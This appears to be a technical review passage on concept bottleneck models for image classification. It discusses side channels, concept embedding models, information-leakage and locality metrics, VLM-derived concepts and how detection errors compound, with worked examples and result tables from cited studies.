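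The hybrid version of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc CBM adds the extra information at the final step. A second predictor, h, uses the backbone's feature vector v directly, and the model adds its output to the concept-based output f(ĉ), giving f(ĉ) + h(v). Correcting a concept changes f(ĉ) exactly as it would without h and does not change h(v). A developer can also switch off h to see what the concepts predict by themselves.

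If every part is linear, this model can match any linear probe, whatever its concepts are. The totals are W_f W_c v + W_h v, where W_h is the weight matrix of h, so setting W_h = W − W_f W_c reproduces a probe with weights W. The full model's accuracy is therefore not evidence about the concept set.

In the side channel of Havasi and colleagues, the model draws extra values z from a distribution that depends on the image, makes a prediction from each draw together with the concepts, and averages the predictions. After a correction, the model uses the new concept value but still draws z from the same distribution.

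### Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model (CEM) carries the extra information inside the concepts, not in a separate side channel. The label predictor normally receives a mixture of each concept's "present" and "absent" vectors, and a correction replaces the mixture with one of the two. Both vectors contain information from the image, and the correction doesn't change them. In the robots benchmark, each vector has 16 numbers and there are twelve concepts, so the label predictor receives 192 numbers computed from the image even when someone has corrected every concept.

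A fully corrected CEM can therefore exceed the maximum accuracy that its named concepts allow. With 22 concepts on CUB, that maximum is about 85%, but the CEM that Marcou and colleagues trained passed 90% after they corrected all 22. The accuracy of a fully corrected ordinary CBM measures how well the label predictor uses the true concepts, whereas a CEM's accuracy also depends on whatever other information its vectors contain.

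Parisini and colleagues conclude that this extra information about the label is the main reason CEMs are so accurate. They also find that the vectors for one concept contain information about other concepts. They identify another kind of leakage, which they call alignment leakage, in models that simulate corrections during training, as CEMs do. They argue that CEMs, which were presented as a way past the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, are still subject to it and favour accuracy.

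Skirzyński and colleagues applied Parisini and colleagues' two leakage scores to the robots. The CEM scored about twice as high as the ordinary CBM on both, with 0.098 versus 0.052 for extra information about the label and 0.024 versus 0.012 for extra information about other concepts. These scores come from a single training run, but they agree with what we would expect from the design.

Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the model encodes this in its representation of tumour grade, its recommendation may be better, but a clinician can't check that information. Correcting the tumour grade may also change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

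### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra measure how much a model depends on its side channel by fixing the side channel to the same value for every image, such as its average over the training data. In this setting, which they call bottleneck mode, the image can affect the prediction only through the concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the percentage of images for which the model makes the same prediction in normal mode and bottleneck mode.

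Suppose that r averages 0.1 in the raven example. In normal mode, with r = 0.9, the difference was 0.3 and the model predicted "raven". In bottleneck mode, with r = 0.1, the difference is −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5 and the model predicts "crow". The two modes disagree, so this photograph lowers the SIS. If they agree on 60% of 1,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 64%. Debot and Marra give 58% to 62%, which is narrower than the interval their own formula produces.

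When concepts are missing, a model can't recover the lost accuracy without losing some interpretability. If it is right on A% of images in normal mode and B% in bottleneck mode, its predictions must differ between the modes on at least (A − B)% of images. With nine concepts on AwA2, B can't exceed about 76% unless the concept scores leak, so a model with 92% accuracy in normal mode can have an SIS of at most about 84%.

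A high SIS doesn't guarantee that corrections will work, though. Suppose the concepts favour "raven" by 0.1 and the side channel, whose contribution averages 0 across the training images, favours it by 5. Both modes predict "raven", so the image counts as independent of the side channel. But if a correction moves the concept total by 2 towards "crow", the model still predicts "raven" because the side channel's contribution is larger.

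An earlier measure, the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues, estimates I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X), the information about the label in the concepts divided by that in the concepts and image together. The estimate compares predictions that use side-channel values guessed from the concepts with predictions that use values drawn from the image. Debot and Marra point out that if the side channel merely repeats what the concepts contain, the score can be 1 even when the label predictor gives every named concept a weight of zero. The score misses this reliance on the side channel because it measures only whether the channel adds information. The SIS measures whether switching the channel off changes the prediction.

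### Penalising the side channel

Debot and Marra also use the idea behind the SIS in training, by adding a penalty for differences between the class probabilities of the two modes. The developer sets the penalty's weight according to how much accuracy they will give up for independence. Debot and Marra tested this on the digit sums and on CelebA, a dataset of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, where the models predicted labels such as "young" from other facial attributes.

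Without the penalty, the most accurate models had low SIS values. This was true even of flexible models on the digit task, where the concepts determine the label and the side channel is unnecessary. With the penalty, these models kept high accuracy and stopped depending on the side channel, and corrections improved their accuracy more than they did without it. On CelebA, the penalty lowered a linear model's accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Many of that model's largest weights for "young" had belonged to unnamed units, but with the penalty the largest belonged to named concepts such as grey hair.

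Part of the improvement in the SIS may come from how Debot and Marra measured it. For most models trained without the penalty, bottleneck mode replaced each side-channel vector with the average of all of them, which may not resemble any vector the label predictor had seen. Such a mismatch alone could change many predictions and make these models look more dependent on the side channel than they are. Models trained with the penalty learned a suitable replacement vector during training.

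With the penalty, linear models on the digit task could either be highly accurate while relying completely on the side channel, or be independent of it with very low accuracy. These models had been using the side channel for calculations that a linear layer can't do. For example, if the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, one extra unit can detect "the first but not the second", another can detect the reverse, and a linear layer can add them up. A model may therefore rely heavily on a side channel even when the concept set is complete.

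### Should the side channel be independent of the concepts?

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, try to stop the side channel from duplicating the concepts. If the side channel also encodes "black wings", the label predictor may use that copy, so that correcting the concept score doesn't change the predicted label.

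They compare three methods. The first, iterative normalisation, repeatedly transforms the concepts and the extra units during training to make them less correlated. The second penalises the covariance between concepts and extra units. As printed, this penalty omits the covariance between each concept and the extra unit with the same index, so that unit could still copy the concept. These two methods detect only linear relationships. The third penalises an upper bound on the mutual information between the concepts and the extra units, which is zero only if they are fully independent.

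Zabounidis and colleagues test the result by swapping the extra units of one image with those of another. If the concepts are complete and the extra units don't duplicate them, accuracy should stay about the same. They also swap the concepts between images, which in that case should reduce accuracy almost to chance.

Making a side channel independent of the named concepts discards some of the missing information when that information is related to the concepts. If most black birds in a dataset are large, a side channel that carries size will also carry some information about black plumage. Making it independent of plumage would remove some of its information about size. Debot and Marra add that independence doesn't limit how much the model relies on the side channel, since information unrelated to the concepts can still pass through it.

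Marcou and colleagues take the opposite approach and make use of the dependence. Their residual stochastic CBM treats the concept logits and the extra logits as draws from one multivariate normal distribution, whose means and covariances the network computes for each image. When a person corrects the concepts, the expected values of the extra logits change from μ_r to

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

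where μ_c holds the expected concept logits, z_c the corrected ones, Σ_cc the covariances among the concepts, and Σ_rc those between the extra units and the concepts.

Suppose a model has one concept, "large", with a probability of 0.20 and so a logit of −1.4. This logit has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the logit of an extra unit, which starts at 0. If a birder confirms that the bird is large, and the model represents "present" as a probability of 0.95, the concept's logit rises by 4.3 to 2.9. The correction also raises the logit of the extra unit, which is the side channel, by about 0.5 × 4.3, or 2.2, so that unit's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

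Before any concepts were corrected, this model with 20 extra units was 68.2% accurate on CUB with 22 concepts and 91.8% accurate on AwA2 with nine. The hard CBMs reached 47.9% and 68.2%, so the extra units closed most or all of the accuracy gap between the hard CBMs and the opaque network. Correcting all the concepts on CUB raised accuracy above 90%.

However, the covariances aren't enough to keep the model correctable. When Marcou and colleagues increased the number of extra units to 500, correcting concepts barely changed label accuracy unless training also penalised wrong labels after simulated corrections. They suggest this may be because the expected values of the concepts and extra units can rise and fall together across a dataset while the covariance for each image stays small. A correction then has little effect on the extra units, even if they contain much of the same information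 as the concepts.

### Why extra information didn't rescue the robots models

The robots benchmark shows how specific designs fail when a concept is missing. Skirzyński and colleagues trained all the models on the discovered set, which lists six foot shapes but not whether feet are pointy. These are the accuracies before and after corrections with true values:

| Model | No corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
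|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 85.8% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 74.0% | 72.5% | 74.5% | 84.3% |

The opaque network reached 88% accuracy. The CEM matched it after one correction but improved little with more. Its vectors contain the missing information about pointy feet, but in a form that classifiers trained on familiar feet can't reliably decode. Skirzyński and colleagues also checked whether the CEM's label predictor uses this information, by measuring how much more its output favours "Glorp" for pointy feet than for flat ones. The difference was between 7.6 and 13.3 logits for familiar feet. For unfamiliar feet, it was 7.7 in one of four training runs and between 0.1 and 1.6 in the others.

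The exception shows that the design doesn't make the failure inevitable. In that run, the CEM was 83% accurate on robots with unfamiliar feet, above the 77% cap for a model with no information about their feet. In the other three runs, it reached only 71% to 74%. Whether a CEM compensates for a missing concept seems to depend partly on chance.

ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. A correction replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Training fits these two vectors to the concept detector, so if the detector can't recognise a concept, the two vectors end up nearly identical. This happens with knees, which are too small to make out at this resolution. Correcting "knees" removes the information the original vector carried about the image and adds almost none, which explains why a few corrections lower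 accuracy.

The problem is worse when one class is rare. Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the experiment with a complete concept set and a rule that makes 87.5% of the robots Glorps. ProbCBM classified every robot as a Glorp, and correcting up to three concepts left its accuracy at about 87%. With the same number of corrections, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 93.3% for the CEM and from 83.9% to 96.6% for the ordinary CBM. The CEM also learns representations of "present" and "absent", but because its training includes random corrections, the label loss pushes the two representations apart whenever the difference helps predict the label.

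ECBM, the energy-based model, predicts the label directly from the image until someone corrects a concept, and from the concepts afterwards. The first correction can therefore lower accuracy, since it replaces a prediction based on the whole image with one based on concepts that are mostly still uncorrected. ECBM's leakage scores are close to zero only because its initial predictions don't use the concepts.

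ECBM's initial predictions are also 8 points less accurate when it has to learn the incomplete concepts. Without the concept terms in the loss, accuracy is 6 points higher on robots with familiar feet and 11 points higher on robots with unfamiliar feet.

Skirzyński and colleagues blame the incomplete concept set, and ECBM's accuracy of 87.3% with the full set supports this explanation. But incompleteness can't be the whole explanation, because when CLIP labeled the same twelve concepts, ECBM was 83.8% accurate before corrections, almost 10 points better than with the true labels. Telling six foot shapes apart in a 32 × 32 image may take up capacity that the encoding needs for the task label, and CLIP's labels may be easier to learn.

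## How far does the meaning of a concept depend on the encoder?

A user who reads "black wings: 0.95" assumes that the bird has black wings, that the encoder based the score on the wings, and that the score would fall if the wings were white and the rest of the bird were unchanged. The first assumption can be true even when the other two are false. A raven's wings, beak and tail are all black, so an encoder that responds only to the beak will still score the wings correctly in photographs of ravens.

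### Does the encoder detect the concept?

On the knee x-rays, detecting the concepts is the main source of error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports that a label predictor given the true values of all ten concepts had a root mean square error of 0.16 in the severity grade. The same predictor's error was 0.44 when it was given the concept encoder's scores instead.

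They also trained models that had only one of the ten concepts. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, whereas predicting from the concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. A score that predicts the grade so much better than the concept it is named after must contain something else, probably an estimate of the grade. Independently trained models had errors between 0.58 and 0.79, close to those from the true values. What a score measures can therefore depend on the training regime, even when the images and annotations stay the same.

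Concept accuracy, the usual check on whether an encoder detects the concepts, is weak evidence of detection on CUB because every member of a species has the same concept labels. An encoder could guess the species and output that species' 112 values without having to look for a wing. Suppose it got the species right for 82% of photographs, about as often as the opaque network of Koh and colleagues, and the species it confused shared 80% of their values. Its concept accuracy would then be 82% + 0.18 × 80% = 96.4%.

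### Does the encoder look at the right part of the image?

Margeloiu and colleagues examined this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, starts from an image of random noise, gradually turns it into the photograph, and adds up how strongly the score responds to each pixel at each step. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. For "leg colour" they missed the leg, and for "bill shape" they were mostly outside the bill. This happened with both the jointly trained and the independently trained model, on images where both predicted the concept correctly.

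*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. The bird's eye often received much of the relevance, even for concepts unrelated to the eye. The models could also score a part, such as the bill, when it was not visible in the image.

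Margeloiu and colleagues have too little evidence for their conclusion that the concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. They show saliency maps for a few concepts and photographs, without a numerical measure, and they acknowledge that existing saliency methods may not suit CBMs. All the maps they print are of birds, whose concept labels are assigned by species. An encoder can therefore predict a bird's wing pattern from anything that identifies its species, which encourages it to use the whole bird. Maps of the knee x-rays, whose labels describe the individual image, would have been a fairer test.

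*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) tests how changes to an image affect the encoder's score for a concept. It defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine the concept, such as the wing for "black wings". An encoder respects locality if changes outside that region don't affect the score. The paper proposes three metrics to measure this.

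Locality leakage, which has nothing to do with leaked label information, keeps the local region fixed and searches for the change elsewhere that moves the score most. For concept j and image x, it is

max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)| over all images x′ that match x inside the region

averaged over the concepts. The ideal value is 0 and the worst is 1.

Locality intervention uses only real images. It compares x with other images in the dataset that have the same true value for the concept, and takes the largest difference in score. The wing itself can differ between those images, so this metric also counts ordinary detection errors.

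Locality masking blacks out part of the image. Hiding the wing should change the score for "black wings" a lot, and hiding the tail should hardly change it.

The most controlled test uses images with up to eight positions, each of which holds a triangle or a square independently of the others, so there are no shortcuts to learn. Networks with three to seven layers all identified every shape correctly, yet their locality leakage was at least 0.4, and above 0.9 for seven layers. Early stopping, weight decay and adversarial training failed to produce a network with both perfect accuracy and low locality leakage. By two established measures, these networks leaked almost no information at any depth, so an encoder's scores can contain almost no leaked information and still depend on the wrong pixels.

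High locality leakage doesn't show that an encoder normally relies on the wrong pixels, though. The search can produce images unlike any real one, and such searches can fool most neural networks. Masking gives a different picture. These are the average changes in a concept's score (COCO is a dataset of everyday scenes, with ten kinds of object as the concepts):

| Dataset | Model | Concept's own part hidden | Another part hidden |
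|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the shapes, the ordinary CBM has the worst possible locality leakage, 1.0, but by far the best masking result. Hiding an object changes its own scores by 0.5, about what one would expect if the model could only guess, and hiding a different object changes them by 0.05. The CEM and ProbCBM have lower locality leakage (0.72 and 0.64), but their scores for an object change almost as much when a different object is hidden as when the object itself is. Raman and colleagues recommend these two models partly because of their lower locality leakage,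 although the ordinary CBM does better on masking. The masking figures for the shapes need some caution because, according to the caption of their table, masking was not evaluated on that dataset.

On CUB, which part is hidden makes almost no difference. The changes are small partly because most concepts are absent from any given bird, and a wing that isn't red still isn't red when it is blacked out. But that can't explain why hiding an unrelated part has just as much effect. When Raman and colleagues looked only at confident scores for tail colour and tail shape, even large masks over the tail barely changed them. The encoder probably infers the tail from the rest of the bird. The ordinary CBM does better on COCO, where the labels record what is in each photograph.

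### What happens when concepts stop occurring together?

Raman and colleagues offer a theorem on how far an encoder can get without looking at a concept at all. Suppose it already knows some concepts perfectly, and s rules link them to an unknown one, such as "if the beak is black, the tail is black". If each rule is right at least 1 − α of the time, and its condition holds for at least a fraction β of birds, then some predictor that uses only the known concepts has an error rate of at most

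α + (1 − β)ˢ

With ten rules that are each right 95% of the time and each apply to half of the birds, the bound on the error rate is 0.05 + 0.5¹⁰, or about 5.1%, so an encoder could predict "black tail" with about 95% accuracy without ever using the tail.

The second term is the chance that no rule applies, assuming that the conditions hold independently of one another. The theorem as printed doesn't state this assumption. If black beaks, wings and crowns always occurred together, ten rules would cover no more birds than one. The general point still holds, since a single reliable rule that applies to most birds is enough for high accuracy.

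More varied training data should make such rules less reliable. In Raman and colleagues' experiments, locality intervention fell as they trained on more of the available concept combinations. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 on the shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. But training on more combinations also meant training on more images, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

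Testing an encoder on unusual combinations requires images of them. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher used a synthetic dataset in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023). *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as finding that CBMs struggle to classify attributes when the concepts are highly correlated.

SUB is a set of realistic synthetic images for testing models trained on CUB. Each image shows a familiar species with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators asked for such a bird tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two images from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each early step, they average the generator's predictions for the two images wherever the predictions are similar. They then let the images develop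 separately and keep only the blue jay. A visual question-answering model selects the best 50 of 500 images for each combination, and human annotators remove unreliable attributes and combinations. The final set has 38,400 images covering 33 species and 32 substituted attributes.

Bader and colleagues found that none of the CBMs and VLMs they tested could reliably detect the substituted attributes. In one example, a CBM gave a blue jay with a yellow crown the same concept values as an ordinary blue jay, including the blue crown. They conclude that the models infer concepts from the species instead of reading them from the image.

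Synthetic images differ from photographs in other ways, which could account for some of the errors. But Bader and colleagues used only species that a CUB-trained classifier recognised in all 20 generated test images, and their filters favour images in which the new attribute is easy to see. Species-wide labels can't explain all the errors either, because leading VLMs and CBMs trained on image-level labels also failed. A VLM may have learned from captions that blue jays have blue crowns. Whatever the cause, the concept scores are least reliable for unusual cases, which users are most likely to want to check.

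### Right labels from wrong concepts

A model can also predict every label correctly while getting every concept wrong. Suppose an image shows two coins, and the label is 1 when exactly one is heads. If the encoder classifies every head as a tail and every tail as a head, the model can still predict every label correctly, because reversing both coins doesn't change whether they differ. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

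This problem isn't leakage, because each score is either 0 or 1 and carries exactly as much information as the true value of its coin. Rounding the scores therefore wouldn't help. Correcting them does expose the problem. If the coins are heads and tails, the encoder reports tails and heads. Correcting only the first score gives heads and heads, and the model wrongly predicts 0. Correcting the second as well restores the right prediction.

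Good concept annotations prevent this, because the concept loss penalises every swapped value. The label loss is already as low as possible, so it can't correct the swap. The risk is therefore greatest when annotations are missing, wrong, or given little weight in training.

### How good are concepts supplied by a vision-language model?

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) compares VLM-based CBMs with an ordinary CBM trained on human annotations. It scores the concepts by AUC and the labels by F1, which is high only if a model finds most members of a class and includes few others.

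On CUB, every VLM-based model except LaBo had a label F1 of at least 60%, close to the ordinary CBM's 69%, but only VLG-CBM detected the concepts well, with an AUC of 79%. On CelebA, every model had a label F1 above 95%, but none had a concept AUC above 50%, which is no better than guessing under the usual definition of AUC. On Shapes3d, a dataset of rendered objects, all the VLM-based models had much lower concept AUC than the ordinary CBM, but the label-free CBM still predicted labels well.

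The VLM-based models predicted labels less accurately when Debole and colleagues restricted them to these concept lists instead of larger vocabularies. The ordinary CBM predicted labels well from the same concepts, so the lists themselves weren't the problem. Debole and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary lets label information through even if the concepts mean nothing, which is consistent with the linear bypass.

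*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) attributes the poor concepts to overreliance on the VLM's responses, which can be erratic. Even VLG-CBM's higher AUC may overstate how well it detects individual attributes. If the comparison used CUB's usual species-wide labels, a model that recognises species will also score well on concepts, and the way VLG-CBM labels its training images encourages it to recognise species.

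An average also may not show which concepts are wrong. In the robots benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, look at each robot and correct its concepts. It was right about 80% of the time, the same as a simulated expert. With the full concept set and at most one correction per robot, the expert raised the CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, while the language model lowered it to 83.9%. The expert was equally reliable on every concept, but the language model was right only half the time about knees, which need correcting most often. When they swapped only the two sets of answers about knees, the CBM's accuracy was 84.0% with the expert and 88.5% with the language model.

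### Does the backbone matter more than the VLM?

For CBMs whose encoders learn to imitate a VLM's concept scores, Tapli and colleagues tested every pairing of four backbones and four VLMs on ImageNet100. These are the label accuracies, with one column for each backbone:

| VLM | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 | Franca | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.16% | 92.22% | 93.66% | 95.84% |
| SAIL | 85.56% | 89.28% | 88.40% | 93.56% |
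| FLAIR | 87.00% | 89.68% | 90.08% | 93.84% |
| SigLIP | 90.12% | 91.74% | 93.68% | 96.14% |
| None (linear probe) | 91.30% | 92.72% | 94.10% | 96.56% |

Tapli and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more than the VLM. Accuracy rises by 6.9 points from the weakest backbone to the strongest, averaged over the VLMs, compared with 3.7 points from the weakest VLM to the strongest, averaged over the backbones.

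But most of the backbone's effect on accuracy is already present in the linear probe, which uses no concepts. The VLM has more influence than the backbone on how far each CBM's accuracy falls below its probe's. The average shortfall ranges from 0.7 points with SigLIP to 4.5 with SAIL, but only from 1.7 to 3.3 across the backbones.

The grid doesn't measure whether the concept scores are right. ImageNet100 has no concept annotations to compare them with, and Tapli and colleagues check them only by showing the top five concepts for a few classes and describing them as well matched. They also don't repeat the grid with gibberish concepts, which would show how much each accuracy depends on what the concepts mean.

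Tapli and colleagues' entropy metric for concept sets suggests that a VLM's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it separates relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. On ImageNet100, SAIL separates the relevant concepts from Roman law terms far more clearly than the other VLMs do, yet it has the lowest accuracy with every backbone. CLIP and SigLIP, the two most accurate VLMs, barely separate the two sets (the entropies are 4.479 and 4.480 for CLIP, and 4.494 and 4.534 for SigLIP). Similarity scores vary in scale and spread from one VLM to another, so Tapli and colleagues advise judging the relevance of a concept set separately for each VLM.

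### How small detection errors add up

Some decisions are right only if every concept is right. If a decision depends on m concepts and the encoder gets each one wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ

With 27 concepts, an error rate of 1% per concept spoils about 24% of cases, and 3% spoils about 56%.

Skirzyński and colleagues study such a task with images of completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9. These 27 conditions are the concepts, and the label is 1 only if all of them hold. Some of the digits are handwritten. They are legible at 50 pixels per cell but hard to read at 10.

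At 50 pixels, the CBM's concept accuracy is 97.5%, and 25.4% of boards have at least one wrong concept. At 10 pixels, these figures are 92.3% and 58.7%. If the errors were independent, about 50% of boards at 50 pixels and 89% at 10 would have at least one wrong concept. The real shares are lower because the errors cluster, as one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once. The same calculation works much better for the 81 digits. The CBM misreads 0.3% of them at 50 pixels and 1.1% at 10, so we would expect at least one misread digit on 22% and 59% of boards.

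Errors matter most on valid boards, where one wrong concept is enough to make the board look invalid. This happens on 10% of all test boards at 50 pixels and 28% at 10 pixels. An invalid board breaks at least two conditions, so it looks valid only if the model misses all of them.

To see what this costs in practice, Skirzyński and colleagues let each model leave uncertain boards to a person, and require 99% accuracy on the boards it does label. Their measure of work saved is the share of boards the model labels, minus the average share of concepts a person has to check. Here "3 checks" means that a person checks up to three concepts on each board the model is unsure about:

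| Model | 50 pixels, no checks | 50 pixels, 3 checks | 10 pixels, no checks | 10 pixels, 3 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 79.8% | 81.9% | 58.8% | 66.6% |
| CEM | 72.5% | 80.5% | 36.4% | 41.6% |
| ProbCBM | 79.5% | 80.3% | 39.6% | 40.5% |
| ECBM | 53.1% | 67.1% | 34.5% | 54.0% |
| Opaque network | 2.6% | – | 4.3% | – |

When concept accuracy falls by about 5 points, the work saved by the CBM falls by 21 points, and three checks per board recover only part of that loss. The opaque network saves almost no work at either resolution, because it has to learn the whole rule at once and is rarely confident enough to meet the target. Compounding errors in the CBM are therefore no reason to prefer the opaque network here.

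Detection errors don't account for all the boards the CBM leaves unlabeled. Even when a person checks every concept, the CBM labels only 88.5% of boards at either resolution. For boards that break just two conditions, its label predictor gives an average probability of 0.89 that the board is valid, so it can't safely label them even with perfect concepts.

Detection errors also do more harm when the accuracy target is stricter. With a target of 90%, the CBM can label 99.4% of boards without any checks at 50 pixels and 94.5% at 10 pixels. With a target of 95%, it can label 94.8% at 50 pixels and 77.4% at 10 pixels.

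## How can leakage be measured, and what do the measures miss?

Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on 3dshapes, a dataset of rendered objects, and both predicted the concepts and the label with 100% accuracy. When the team set every concept score to its true value, one model's label accuracy stayed at 100% and the other's fell to about 33%. Standard accuracy doesn't distinguish these models, so researchers have developed measures of the extra information in the concept scores.

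### Extra information about the label and about other concepts

Parisini and colleagues define two scores. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i compares how much the predicted score ĉᵢ and the true value cᵢ each reveal about the label:

CTLᵢ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y) )

A model's CTL is the average over its concepts. A negative difference means the model has learned the concept poorly, so the formula replaces the difference with 0.

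In the coin example, the label is the majority of three coins, and H(y) is 1 bit. The true value of c₁ carries 0.189 bits about the label. The leaky score₁ reveals the first and third coins. Half the time these agree and determine the majority. Otherwise the majority depends on the second coin, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Score₁ therefore carries 0.5 bits, an excess of 0.311. Score₂ is the true value of c₂ and has no excess, so the model's CTL is 0.156.

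Because the formula divides by H(y), the scale of CTLᵢ depends on the number of classes. One leaked bit adds 1 to CTLᵢ on a balanced yes/no task but about 0.13 on CUB, which has 200 species, so CTL values from different datasets aren't comparable.

Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes a similar comparison for each pair of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) )

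A model's ICL is the average over all pairs. Subtracting the second term accounts for concepts that actually occur together, such as black wings and black tails.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is clearly higher and the other clearly lower, they draw no conclusion about which model leaks more.

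### Estimating mutual information from samples

These formulas use probabilities, which researchers must estimate from a limited number of images. Counting is enough for the coins because score₁ takes only four values, but a real score can take any value between 0 and 1. Sorting the scores into bins 0.1 wide would put 0.999 and 0.990 together and miss the narrow version of the coin leak. If the bins were so narrow that each image had its own, even random noise would seem to determine the label.

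Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which adapts to the data by using each image's nearest neighbours (three, in their experiments). For example, with a yes/no label whose values are equally common, the estimator widens an interval around an image's score until it contains three other images with the same label. If the score carries no information about the label, the interval will also contain about three images with the opposite label. Half of the neighbours then share the image's label, as in the whole dataset, and the image contributes log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits. If all the neighbours share its label, it contributes log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The estimate is roughly the average contribution over all images.

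ICL has a further problem with graded scores because it also divides by their entropies. Parisini and colleagues state that this keeps ICL between 0 and 1, since the information a variable carries about itself equals its entropy. That holds for variables with a limited number of values, but a continuous score carries infinite information about itself. Its differential entropy, the usual substitute for entropy, is never positive if the score lies between 0 and 1. ICL values therefore depend on how the software estimates entropy, and it is safest to compare only values computed with the same code and the same number of images.

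### Concepts represented by vectors

Estimates become much less reliable when each concept is a vector. The CEMs that Parisini and colleagues trained use 16 numbers per concept. If 1,000 vectors were spread evenly over a 16-dimensional cube, a smaller cube containing three of them would need to span about 70% of the range in every dimension, whereas for a single number, an interval covering 0.3% of the range would be enough. A vector's nearest neighbours may therefore not be very similar to it. Real vectors form clusters, which helps, but the bias still depends on the number of dimensions.

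For CEMs, CTL would subtract an estimate for a single binary value from an estimate for a 16-number vector. These estimates have different biases, so Parisini and colleagues drop the subtraction. They report the average of I(vᵢ; y)/H(y), where vᵢ is the mixed vector that the label predictor receives for concept i. They also report how much information each vector contains about its own concept and about the other concepts.

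These averages can't show how much of the information is leakage, because a relevant concept should carry some information about the label. They are comparable only between models whose vectors have the same length. Among the CEMs, label accuracy rose and fell with the amount of label information in the vectors, but not with concept accuracy. Stronger concept supervision made each vector more informative about both its own concept and the others.

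How much leakage a researcher finds in a CEM can depend on which part they measure. When Parisini and colleagues applied CTL and ICL to the concept probabilities that a CEM shows its user, both scores fell as supervision increased. But the label predictor doesn't use those probabilities directly, and the vectors it does use still contained the extra information.

Their score for alignment leakage compares the two vectors that a CEM computes for each concept. It measures how much more information about the label is in the vector that a correct intervention would select than in the other vector. The score was clearly above zero on CUB and on a version of the majority task, but not on the other three datasets. When the score is high, correcting a concept can improve accuracy partly because the correction selects the vector with more information about the label.

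### Earlier impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, had already proposed two measures, which use prediction instead of mutual information. For the oracle impurity score (OIS), they train small networks to predict the true value of each concept j from the score for each concept i. The resulting AUCs form a k × k matrix, π(ĉ, c). They build a second matrix, π(c, c), by predicting from true values instead. Then

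OIS = (2/k) × ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The leaky coin model has an OIS of 0. Score₁ predicts c₁ perfectly and c₂ no better than chance, just as the true value of c₁ does. The leaked information is about the third coin, which isn't an annotated concept.

The OIS can also be above 0 without leakage, because it counts both missing and extra information. For example, if a hard CBM detects three unrelated concepts with 90% accuracy, each diagonal entry is 0.9 instead of 1, and the OIS is about 0.12. This may partly explain why Parisini and colleagues found OIS values for hard CBMs as high as those of some leaky models. CTL and ICL were not significantly different from zero for the same hard CBMs.

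The niche impurity score (NIS) measures information about a concept that is spread over several scores. For each threshold β from 0 to 1, it discards every score whose correlation with concept j exceeds β, and a network predicts concept j from the remaining scores. The NIS is the AUC averaged over all concepts and thresholds, so 0.5 should mean no impurity.

However, if a concept's own score has a correlation of 0.8 with the concept, that score is not removed at any threshold above 0.8. With the 90% accurate detectors, the NIS would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, even though nothing has leaked. Parisini and colleagues found that the NIS was high for all their hard CBMs and tended to fall as leakage rose.

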